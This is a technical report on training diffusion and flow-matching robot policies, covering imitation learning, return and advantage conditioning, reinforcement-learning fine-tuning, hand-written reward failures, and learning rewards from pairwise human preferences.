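# Training generative robot policies from human preferences instead of hand-written rewards

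## How diffusion and flow-matching robot policies work

A robot policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to a robot's next movements. In preference training, a person, or a program standing in for one, compares two examples of robot behaviour and marks the better one, and training makes the policy more likely to behave that way. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs a numerical score for behaviour, and a good score is hard to write down for many physical tasks. Many of these policies are generative, meaning they sample actions from a learned probability distribution, much as an image generator produces pictures. This report covers two kinds, diffusion policies and flow-matching policies, whose inner workings largely determine which training methods suit them.

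Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block on a green one. Time advances in environment steps t, perhaps ten a second. At each step, the cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, the policy outputs an action (such as a target position for the gripper and how far to open it), and the scene moves to a new state. The sequence of states and actions over an attempt is a trajectory, ξ. A reward is a number for a single step. The simplest choice for the blocks is 1 at the step where the red block first rests on the green one and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, so here it is 1 for a finished stack and 0 for a failure. Some algorithms discount, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025),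 a method for adapting a trained policy to new preferences, sets up its problem in these terms.

### Imitation, and the trouble with averages

Imitation learning does without the reward. People steer the arm through the task by remote control, the system records each observation together with the action the person took, and training fits a network to those pairs. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. In its oldest form the network π outputs one action for an observation o, and training minimises the squared distance to the demonstrated action a:

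E‖π(o) − a‖²

The function that minimises this expression gives the average demonstrated action for each observation. This works well enough when the demonstrators agree. But if a tall bottle stands between the gripper and the red block, and half the demonstrators go round it on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the bottle. The demonstrated actions here have a distribution with two separate peaks, one for each route. A distribution with separate peaks is called multimodal, and each peak is a mode.

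### A diffusion policy, step by step

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a remedy adapted from image generation. The network refines random noise into a movement, so different noise can lead to different movements.

1. The policy takes in the last few observations, Oₜ.
2. The sampler draws Gaussian noise, Aᴷ, in the shape of an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. For 16 actions of 7 numbers each, that makes 112 random numbers.
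3. A network ε̂ estimates the noise in the current chunk. The sampler subtracts a portion of the estimate, adds a little fresh noise z, and repeats this for K denoising steps, counting k down from K to 1:

   Aᵏ⁻¹ = α · (Aᵏ − γ · ε̂(Oₜ, Aᵏ, k) + z), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

4. The result, A⁰, is the finished action chunk. The robot executes the first part of it, and the cycle starts again with new observations.

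The numbers α, γ and σ follow a fixed schedule that depends on k. Training runs the process backwards. It takes a chunk A from the demonstrations, picks a denoising step k at random, adds noise ε of the size that belongs to that step, and penalises the network's error in recovering the noise:

L = ‖ε − ε̂(Oₜ, A + ε, k)‖²

The full training objective is this loss averaged over demonstrations, steps and noise draws. Its value for a single action, called the denoising error, serves later as a substitute for a quantity that takes a lot of computation to calculate.

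The policy generates a chunk of actions instead of a single action so that the arm keeps to one route for a while. With one action per draw, the arm could start round the bottle on the left and a tenth of a second later draw an action that belongs to the right-hand route. But if the robot executes too much of a chunk, it reacts late when something moves. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. Speed also depends on the number of denoising steps, since each requires a pass through the network. They trained with 100 denoising steps and, using a faster sampler, ran the robot with 10, which took about 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

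The results made the method popular. Chi and colleagues reported that it improved success rates by an average of 46.9 per cent over earlier methods across 15 simulated and real tasks. In Push-T, one of the real tasks, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into a marked outline. Their policy, trained on 136 human demonstrations, succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the better of two older designs.

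### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the staircase of denoising steps with a continuous motion. Let the flow time u run from 0, where there is only noise ε, to 1, where there is a demonstrated action chunk a, and join the two by a straight line:

aᵤ = (1 − u) · ε + u · a

A point on that line travels at the constant velocity a − ε. Training draws a chunk, some noise and a time u, and fits a network v to that velocity:

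L = ‖v(aᵤ, u, o) − (a − ε)‖²

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of formulas for robot actions. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in small steps of size δ, replacing a with a + δ · v(a, u, o) until u reaches 1. It adds no more noise during these steps, so the starting noise and the observation together determine the action.

Both losses are squared errors, and a squared error was what drove the gripper into the bottle. The averaging does come back, but only for part of the journey. Shrink the action to one number, −1 for passing the bottle on the left and +1 for the right, with the demonstrations evenly split. The velocity that minimises the loss at position x and time u is then

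v = (tanh(u·x / (1 − u)²) − x) / (1 − u)

At u = 0 this equals −x, so every sample first moves toward zero, the useless average of −1 and +1. A sample that began at 0.2 moves inward until u is roughly 0.4. After that the tanh term is larger and moves it out to +1, while samples that began below zero end at −1. This is why *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) observes that generated paths curve although every training line is straight. The paths curve because the network has to average the directions of the training lines where they cross.

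### Do trained policies keep both routes?

In theory, a generative policy goes left in half its attempts and right in the other half. Chi and colleagues reported such behaviour on the Push-T task, but later work suggests it is fragile.

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started the T-shaped block half a turn from its target, where clockwise and anticlockwise pushing are equally good, and put each demonstration and its mirror image in the same training batch. All ten policies they trained still settled on one direction, which varied with the random seed and accounted for an average of 97.6 per cent of attempts. An ideal denoiser computed directly from the demonstrations kept the two directions roughly balanced, so the bias comes from what the network learns, not from diffusion itself. Matching each training action with nearby noise, instead of pairing them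 at random as in standard training, raised the share of the neglected direction by a factor of 6 to 14.6 on three simulated tasks.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) challenges the usual explanation that flow-matching policies do well because they can represent several distinct actions. It trained the same networks as plain regressors, which predict a single action, and found that they performed about as well as flow matching on most of 28 benchmarks. Flow matching won by more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame. Even there, executing the mean of 64 sampled actions lowered the success rate only from 0.80 to 0.76. Such a small drop would be unlikely if the samples were split between distinct actions, such as moving to opposite sides of a bottle, because their mean would fall in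 between. Pan and colleagues attribute flow matching's advantage to computing the action in several supervised stages, with noise injected during training.

The bottle example is therefore a good reason to want a generative policy, but it doesn't explain well why such policies score highly on benchmarks. Preference training requires variation among a policy's samples, because if they are all alike there is nothing to choose between. Samples can differ in quality even when they don't form distinct modes. In a representative experiment in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), a pretrained policy facing the same scene succeeded from some noise vectors and failed from others.

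### Vision-language-action models

The policy in that experiment was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Some VLAs output actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, the way a language model outputs text. Others use a diffusion or flow-matching component that outputs continuous actions.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a flow-matching policy. It joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to an "action expert" of 300 million that does the flow matching. Given two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, the model turns noise into a chunk of 50 actions in 10 integration steps, which takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The robot executes 16 or 25 of these actions, depending on the machine, before the model computes a new chunk. Black and colleagues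 trained the model first on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then on smaller, cleaner datasets for particular jobs such as folding laundry. Its successors, π0.5 and π*0.6, kept the flow-matching component.

The sign of the target velocity depends on the direction of time, which differs between papers. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) puts the noise at time 1 and the action at time 0, so the target velocity is ε − a. Black and colleagues print the same target but run time from noise to action, so their integration rule requires a − ε instead.

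### Easy to sample, hard to score

Any of these models can generate an action in a fraction of a second. Computing how likely the policy was to produce a given action is much harder, and this difficulty affects the design of most of the methods in later sections.

Simpler policies have no such difficulty. If a network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, the probability density of any action follows from a formula. For a VLA that writes tokens, one multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion policy can arrive at the same chunk by countless routes through the intermediate noisy chunks, and the density of the chunk is an integral over all of them:

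p(A⁰ | O) = ∫ p(Aᴷ) · p(Aᴷ⁻¹ | Aᴷ, O) · … · p(A⁰ | A¹, O) dA¹ … dAᴷ

Each factor is a bell curve, so the probability of one complete route is easy to compute, but the integral over routes has no practical solution. *πRL* (2025) uses the first fact for flow-based VLAs by working with the whole denoising sequence.

In flow matching a single route leads to each action, and an exact formula exists. One follows the flow back from the action to its starting noise ε and corrects for how much the flow stretched or squeezed the space on the way:

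log p(a | o) = log N(ε; 0, I) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂a) du

The trace tr(∂v/∂a) is the sum of the derivatives of each velocity component with respect to its own action component. A π0 chunk has 50 actions of 18 numbers each, so the exact trace needs 900 derivatives at every point along the path. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says that, because of this term, exact probabilities require too much computation for learning during operation. *π*0.6* (2025) states that the continuous part of its action likelihood "cannot be evaluated exactly".

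As Chi and colleagues explain, the noise network approximates the negative gradient of the log-probability of an action. It can learn this gradient without computing the constant that makes all probabilities sum to one. The need to compute that constant had made an earlier family of policies unstable to train. But the gradient at an action does not give the action's probability. Standard reinforcement-learning and preference losses need probabilities, or at least ratios of them, so methods for generative policies use surrogates, often the training loss itself.

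The same gap affects the usual safeguard in retraining. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for straying from it. The common yardstick is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(a) − log q(a)], with a drawn from p

The divergence of one policy from another measures how much more probable the first policy's actions are under the first policy than under the second, averaged on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the policies are identical. If the reference passes the bottle on the left half the time and the new policy does so nine times in ten, the divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.37. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters. Computing the divergence requires the log-probability of each action under both policies, which diffusion policies do not supply, so Chen and colleagues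 use an upper bound instead.

### What imitation leaves out

Neither training loss distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones. A network that perfectly minimises either loss reproduces the demonstrated behaviours in the proportions in which they occur. If three in ten demonstrators set the red block down crookedly, the policy does the same in about three attempts out of ten. Chi and colleagues say their method inherits limits from behaviour cloning, including poor performance when demonstrations are inadequate, and they suggest using reinforcement learning to learn from suboptimal and negative data. One could also delete the crooked stacks from the data, but deciding which stacks count as crooked already requires a judgement of preference.

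Deleting data does not help when no demonstration shows what the user wants. In examples from Chen and colleagues, a user wants the blocks lined up but the recorded stacks are unstable, or wants the arm to avoid a certain region as it moves. Recording new demonstrations would work, but they estimate that a robust diffusion policy needs 100 to 200 of them for a single task, and the next user may want something else.

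## Training from a given reward, and where hand-written rewards fail

Engineers have two established ways to train a policy that can outperform its demonstrators, and both require someone to supply a reward first. One is to train the network on recorded attempts, each labelled with its return, and then request a high return when running the policy. The other is to let the robot practise and raise the probability of the actions that led to high returns.

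### Requesting a high return

Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues published in 2022, generated whole trajectories of states and actions. Its diffusion model learned from recordings without seeing any reward. A second network learned to estimate the return of a trajectory that still had noise on it, and at each denoising step the sampler shifted the trajectory in the direction that raised this estimate. The technique comes from image generation, where the second network is a classifier, so researchers call it classifier guidance. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, write the corrected noise prediction as

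ε̂ = ε(xₖ, k) − ω · √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ∇ log p(y | xₖ)

Here xₖ is the noisy trajectory, y is the requested property (such as a high return), the square root is the size of the noise at step k, and ω is a scale that sets how strongly guidance steers the trajectory toward y.

Their own model, Decision Diffuser, needs no second network. A single noise network trains with the return as an extra input, and on a random share of the examples a blank, ∅, replaces the return. The network therefore learns to predict noise both with and without the request, and the sampler mixes the two predictions:

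ε̂ = ε(xₖ, ∅, k) + ω · [ε(xₖ, y, k) − ε(xₖ, ∅, k)]

With ω = 0 the request has no effect, and with ω = 1 the model imitates the recorded trajectories that had that return. Larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes those trajectories from the others. This method, called classifier-free guidance, uses the bracketed term in place of a classifier's gradient. This works because the noise prediction follows the negative gradient of the log-probability, and by Bayes' rule the gradient of log p(x | y) minus the gradient of log p(x) is the gradient of log p(y | x).

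Decision Diffuser generates only future states, and a separate small network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. Ajay and colleagues scaled all returns to between 0 and 1 and requested a return of 1. They tested the model on D4RL, a public collection of behaviour recorded in simulation, where a program computes the reward. Over nine locomotion datasets it averaged 81.8 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser, 78.9 for the best of the other methods and 51.9 for plain imitation. The model can also take a constraint instead of a return, such as one block standing higher than another. It met the constraint in 58.0 per cent of simulated stacking trials, compared with 45.6 per cent for Diffuser.

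One control experiment tested a variant of Decision Diffuser that denoised only the current action, given the state and the desired return. This variant is the closest of the paper's models to a diffusion policy, so its results matter more for robot policies than the main results do. On three datasets from a simulated one-legged hopper, it scored 6 to 34 points below Decision Diffuser and also below Diffuser. Much of the benefit evidently came from planning a sequence of future states, which most robot policies don't do.

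### When the request misleads

A user can request a return higher than any in the data, which gives the network an input that was absent from its training data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns of "catastrophic failure" in such cases and proposes a safeguard. During training, the safeguard adds noise to recorded returns so that they exceed the best one in the dataset, and penalises the network if its actions for these inflated returns drift away from the recorded actions. An excessive request then produces behaviour close to the recorded behaviour, which is safer but falls short of the performance the user wanted.

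A return that does occur in the data can be just as misleading if luck produced it. Let μ(a | s) be the share of recorded decisions in state s that chose action a. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on the return g follows

π(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

A policy conditioned on a return g favours actions that were often followed by exactly g, regardless of what other returns tended to follow them. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) construct a case in which this fails badly. For example, suppose a firm grasp always earns 0.9, while a flick of the gripper earns 1 in one attempt out of ten and otherwise nothing. If asked for a return of 1, the policy flicks every time, because the firm grasp never earned a 1, and its average return is 0.1.

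Here a request for 0.9 would have solved the problem. In another of their examples no request would, and that example resembles ordinary robot data, where an attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose a good action succeeds nine times in ten but demonstrators chose it only one time in ten, while a bad action succeeds one time in ten and was chosen the other nine. Half of the recorded successes then come from each action. A policy conditioned on success therefore picks the good action half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent in the data and the 90 per cent it would reach by always picking the good action. If the robot gathers fresh data with the new policy and the engineers condition on success again, the rate rises to 82 per cent.

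*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) sets up a similar problem in the board game Connect Four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The learner can win reliably by playing well to the end, or it can try to win quickly by stacking four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. Most recorded quick wins therefore depend on the opponent's mistake. The equivalent for a robot is dropping a wooden block carelessly and having it land upright by chance.

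Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's average return falls short of the requested one by at most

δ · (1/α + 2) · H²

where δ is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that recorded attempts reach the requested return, and H is the number of steps. In a fully predictable world δ is zero and the shortfall vanishes. But the bound weakens quickly. With 100 steps, one surprise in a thousand and a tenth of the data reaching the target, it allows a shortfall of 120, more than the highest return possible, and so guarantees nothing. The same paper shows that return conditioning in general cannot stitch, meaning that it cannot join the good first half of one mediocre attempt to the good second half of another. The whole attempt has a single score,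 and that score is mediocre in both cases.

### Advantage conditioning on real robots

A revised form of the idea has produced some of the strongest results on physical robots. In *π*0.6*, the company Physical Intelligence conditions its flow-matching VLA on the advantage of each action instead of the return of the whole attempt. The advantage is how much better things went after the action than expected beforehand. The company calls the procedure RECAP.

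It starts from a human judgement. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is then −1 for every step before the last, 0 at the end of a success and a large negative number at the end of a failure. A value network V, which receives camera images and the instruction, learns to predict the return still to come. In a successful attempt that is simply minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage over the next N steps is

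A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

with N = 50 during fine-tuning, or one second of motion. If V predicts 500 more steps before a movement and 430 more one second later, the advantage is −50 − 430 + 500 = 20. The robot has gained 20 steps on its own expected pace.

The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold. During fine-tuning, the engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own recent data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they used a stricter threshold that counted about 10 per cent as positive. When the policy controls the robot, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

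This avoids much of the trouble with returns. The data always contains positive advantages, so the request cannot go beyond the data. A movement that rescues a half-ruined fold counts as good even if the attempt ends badly, which allows some of the stitching that whole-attempt scores prevent. Luck after the first second also matters less, because V replaces what happened then with an average, though luck within that second still counts. The company can also apply classifier-free guidance to the label, but it found that large guidance scales push actions to the edge of the learned range and make the robot move too aggressively, so it relies mainly on the threshold.

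The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. Practice on the robots more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding mixed laundry. Success rates passed 90 per cent on everything except the mixed laundry. The robots also ran for long stretches outside the formal tests, including 13 hours of making espresso.

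For most tasks, those gains come from both the reward and human corrections, because the data included episodes in which an operator took over and corrected the robot. The espresso policy, for example, learned from 414 autonomous episodes and 429 with corrections. RECAP labels every correction "positive" without consulting the value network. The T-shirt and shorts experiment used no corrections, so it isolates the effect of the reward. Two rounds of 300 attempts each raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. The attempts would have taken about 33 hours of robot time if each had used its full 200 seconds.

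In another test, the engineers tried to correct one specific error, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts under a stricter definition of success, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. It is therefore uncertain how much of the change came from the success labels alone. A later test compared advantage conditioning directly with a preference loss.

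### Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Conditioning leaves the training loss as it was and adds an input. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy to increase the expected return directly. The older approach for diffusion models goes through a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return to expect after taking action a in state s. The critic learns by making its estimates consistent from one step to the next. Its loss is

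(r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that looks best there and γ is the discount.

Diffusion-QL combines such a critic with the ordinary imitation loss. It trains the policy to keep its denoising error on the recorded actions low while producing actions that the critic rates highly. *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes this combination as more common than conditioning on the return, and argues that return conditioning limits generalisation because the policy learns to follow the high-return demonstrations. Diffusion-QL does not need action probabilities, because the gradient of Q passes back through the denoising steps to the network's weights. But the critic's errors carry over to the policy. If Q overrates an odd movement that is rare in the data, training steers the policy towards it.

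Policy-gradient methods do without that gradient. They let the policy act, compare each result with what a value network expected, and change the weights in proportion to

∇ log π(a | s) · A

so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. This requires the probability that a diffusion policy cannot supply. DDPO, a 2023 method for image generators, got round the obstacle by treating each denoising step, a draw from a bell curve, as a decision in its own right.

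A robot also has to act repeatedly in a world that responds. In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO), Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) nest the denoising process inside the robot's interaction with the world. Each state combines the robot's situation sₜ with the partly denoised chunk aᵏ⁺¹, and the decision is the slightly cleaner chunk aᵏ. The reward is zero until denoising ends and the robot executes the chunk. Then the situation changes, the sampler draws new noise, and denoising starts again. An episode of 50 chunks with 10 denoising steps each becomes a chain of 500 small decisions, all with computable probabilities.

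On this chain DPPO runs proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. With ρ as the probability of a decision under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

Once ρ has moved outside a narrow band in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no additional gain. Ren and colleagues found that a few choices made this work well. The value network takes the robot's situation as input, but not the partly denoised chunk. Early, noisy denoising steps count for less than late ones. Retraining only the last few denoising steps is often enough.

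In simulation, DPPO outperformed the critic-based methods on manipulation, including Diffusion-QL, although others had predicted that the longer chain would make policy gradients too noisy to be useful. Its success rate exceeded 90 per cent on Transport, a hard two-armed task, when the policy received the simulator's exact state. Ren and colleagues suspect that the other methods did worse because of imperfect critics, which work poorly when reward is rare and action chunks are long. They also trained a policy to attach a table leg, starting from 50 human demonstrations recorded in simulation and using a program that rewarded each completed stage. The policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a physical arm without any real-world training data.

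Flow-matching policies lack even the bell curves, since they add no noise along the way. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* substitutes the training loss for the probability. Its method, Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), freezes π0 and trains a smaller flow network whose output π0 decodes into movements. For each stored sample it measures how far the smaller network's flow-matching loss ℓ has fallen since the robot collected the sample, compares that with the rest of the batch, and turns the result into a stand-in for PPO's ratio:

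Δ = ℓ_old − ℓ_new, z = (Δ − batch mean) / batch standard deviation, ρ = exp(b · z)

The constant b sets how sharply the ratio responds. The ratio rests on the plausible assumption that an action becomes more probable when its loss falls. But the ratio also depends on the other losses in the batch, so an action whose loss has risen still gets a ratio above 1 if the others rose more.

FPO averaged 87.2 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, against 85.5 per cent for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. The comparison omits the unmodified π0, so it is hard to tell how much fine-tuning helped on LIBERO. The gain is clearer on a simulated two-armed cube transfer, where success rose from about 40 to 65 per cent over 1.6 million training steps. Replacing the ratio with a more conventional update cut success on one task from 78.5 to 32.4 per cent. The method as written blocks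 gradients through ρ, which is the only place where the trained network enters the printed policy loss. A program that followed this description exactly would never change the policy, so the working program must differ from it.

Practice on this scale depends on simulators. DPPO collects experience from many simulated robots in parallel. On a simulated running task, it needed significantly more samples than methods that reuse demonstrations during training. On the manipulation tasks, Ren and colleagues trained those methods on up to a million samples, by which point the methods' success had levelled off.

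A physical robot produces new data slowly, so engineers reuse each batch for many updates, and PPO works poorly with reused data. Physical Intelligence tried a PPO variant on the T-shirt task with the same data as RECAP. The company had to restrict the updates severely to keep training stable, and the resulting policy barely improved on the starting one. Weighted imitation, which copies actions in proportion to their advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly. PPO is meant to learn from fresh data, so its weak result here is evidence against using it on old robot recordings, but not against using it in a simulator.

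### What a written reward leaves out

All of these methods are limited by the quality of the reward they receive. The simplest reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is hard to get wrong but may provide nothing to learn from. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a conventional Gaussian policy on the Transport task from camera images, its success rate started at zero and stayed there. Every attempt earned the same return, so no action looked better than any other. Policies that rarely succeed have a similar problem. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about three-quarters of 300-attempt batches contain no successes.

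The usual remedy is shaping, which adds reward for partial progress, such as moving the gripper towards the red block, but each extra term is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an engineer rewards the height of the red block's underside because the block has to rise to get on top of the green one. The robot can also raise that face by tipping the block upside down, which is easier than lifting and placing it.

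*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied this kind of error systematically. It trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments, scored them on the intended rewards, and checked whether those scores fell, and whether they fell abruptly, as the models grew larger. Some of the flawed rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights. In traffic control, for example, the designer has to balance commuting time against the acceleration that causes emissions. Other rewards used the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, or measured it over only part of the relevant domain. None of the environments included a robot arm, but a shaping reward for manipulation also has weights, measurements and a limited scope.

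Some omissions in a hand-written reward show up only on a physical robot. For the table-leg task, Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned a bell-curve policy, which succeeded 88 per cent of the time in simulation. On the physical arm it failed all 20 trials, and the videos suggest that its movements were volatile and jittery. The reward counted only completed stages of the assembly, so a jittery success in simulation scored as high as a smooth one. Adding a term that kept the policy close to its demonstrations raised success on the physical arm to 50 per cent, but lowered success in simulation to 53 per cent.

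Jitter appears in the joint readings, so an engineer could penalise it, though the penalty would still need a sensible weight. Care is harder to measure because no ordinary sensor on a robot arm registers that a fold is neat or that the gripper treated a cup gently. Even success can be difficult to detect. Code can check whether a red block rests on a green one in a simulator, which holds the exact position of every block, but on a real robot the check has to use camera images, in which a hand may hide the block. Physical Intelligence used human raters for this reason among others, and lists its dependence on human labels, corrections and resetting of the scene as a limitation.

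Even experienced designers seem to have these difficulties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. Only one fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Eight of the teams explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had used trial and error, adjusting weights or features until the learned driving satisfied them. A reward designed this way works with one algorithm in the situations the team tested, but there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

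*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as its definition. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, the designer's choice between them doesn't show which one they would want elsewhere, so a robot in a new environment should remain uncertain about which applies. For example, if the designer never saw a wet floor during testing, the written reward isn't evidence of how they want the robot to treat one.

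Reward designers' work is also hard to study because nobody has the correct reward to compare it with. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had 14 robotics experts write rewards for a simplified driving task, and graded the resulting behaviour on seven violations, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. The researchers could list these violations even though they had no true reward function. Preference training relies on the same asymmetry, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't write down as a formula. One branch of preference training still uses reinforcement learning, but fits the reward to human comparisons.

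### When success or failure is enough

Defenders of numerical rewards can reply that these examples apply to elaborate rewards, whereas a plain success-or-failure label is often easy to give. RECAP supports this reply. It used the same reward formula for shirts, boxes and coffee, with no task-specific shaping, and produced policies good enough to assemble packaging in a factory.

It worked there under favourable conditions. The starting policies already succeeded often enough for successes and failures to differ in informative ways. People could judge the outcome by looking at it. Beyond success, the company mostly wanted speed, which a clock can measure. When all these conditions hold, comparisons add little, and success labels have the advantage that a rater needs to watch only one attempt to give one.

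The label is less simple than it sounds, though. RECAP's raters judged each episode on several measures of quality, and the company combined their answers into one verdict. In the collar experiment, "success" came to mean a centred collar that faces up. That is a matter of taste, and another customer may want the shirt folded in thirds. The engineers had to notice the preference, define it and enforce it with about 1,200 attempts.

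A binary label also doesn't show which of two successes is better. Suppose one attempt lowers the red block gently in twelve seconds, and another drops it from a finger's width in eight. Both earn a 1 under the simplest reward. RECAP's reward subtracts a point for every step, so the drop scores higher. A person watching the two side by side can choose the gentle one without specifying how much extra time is acceptable for a gentler placement.

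## What a pairwise comparison tells the learner

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for collecting such judgements. Annotators watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each clip shows a segment of a trajectory, ξ. The program stored the two segments with a label y, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the first, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ for a tie. It discarded pairs that annotators could not compare.

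The annotator compares two clips instead of giving each a score. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips far more consistently than they score them, especially on robot tasks. But the two clips in their experiments usually began in different situations, which makes an answer harder to interpret. A robot that starts on its feet may look better than one that starts on its back, regardless of what either does next.

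### From choices to scores

To learn from the answers, one needs an assumption about how people arrive at them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the scores. For segments, the score R is the sum of a learned reward r̂ over the steps:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(R₁ − R₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

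The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. If the rewards add up to 2 in the first segment and 1 in the second, the chance that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

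The loss follows from asking which rewards make the recorded answers most probable. One answer has probability P if the person chose the first segment and 1 − P if they chose the second. Treating the answers as independent, one multiplies these probabilities over the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising:

L = −Σ [ y · log P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) + (1 − y) · log P(ξ₂ ≻ ξ₁) ]

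This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary two-class classifier, and a network trained on it is a reward model. In the example above, choosing the first segment adds 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the second adds 1.31. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the network gave to the opposite answer, which is 0.27 if the person chose the first segment and 0.73 if they chose the second. Pairs that the network already predicts well therefore have little further effect, while a tie pulls the two scores together.

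The formula implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips grows. But annotators sometimes press the wrong key even on an easy pair, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. Each answer also applies to whole clips and doesn't identify the moment that decided it, so the network has to infer that from many clips. Comparing single frames would avoid this problem, but in their tests the network learned much less from each comparison.

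### Robots trained by comparison

In their system, the policy was trained in simulation on the rewards the network predicted. Meanwhile, people compared clips of the policy's latest behaviour, and the network was refitted to their answers. The policies were conventional networks trained with policy gradients, since diffusion policies did not yet exist.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 scripted labels, computed from each task's true reward, produced policies nearly as good as those trained directly on that reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, but each task had only one run with human labels, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the tasks. On a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than scripted ones, apparently because the people had been told to prefer an upright robot. The researchers also taught a one-legged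 hopper to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

When all the preference labels were collected at the start of training, the policy moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on, and results were poor. Training a policy with a reward model learned from human preferences later became a standard way to fine-tune large language models.

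### What comparisons leave open

Only the difference R₁ − R₂ enters the formula, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. A constant added to the reward at every step also cancels if the segments are equally long. The constant does no harm when every attempt lasts the same time, but it can change the best policy when attempts vary in length. Suppose a robot loses a point per step until it finishes stacking, so the best policy is to finish quickly. Adding 2 to the reward at every step makes it gain a point per step instead, and the best policy is then never to finish. Comparisons between equally long clips in which the robot hasn't finished fit both rewards equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in their experiments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Christiano and colleagues had avoided it by making all episodes the same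 length.

The scale of the fitted rewards reflects how consistently people choose, which need not match how much they care. Doubling every reward, for example, raises the 73 per cent above to 88. The best policy is the same at either scale, but if training also penalises the policy for straying from a reference, the scale affects how much the preferences count relative to the penalty.

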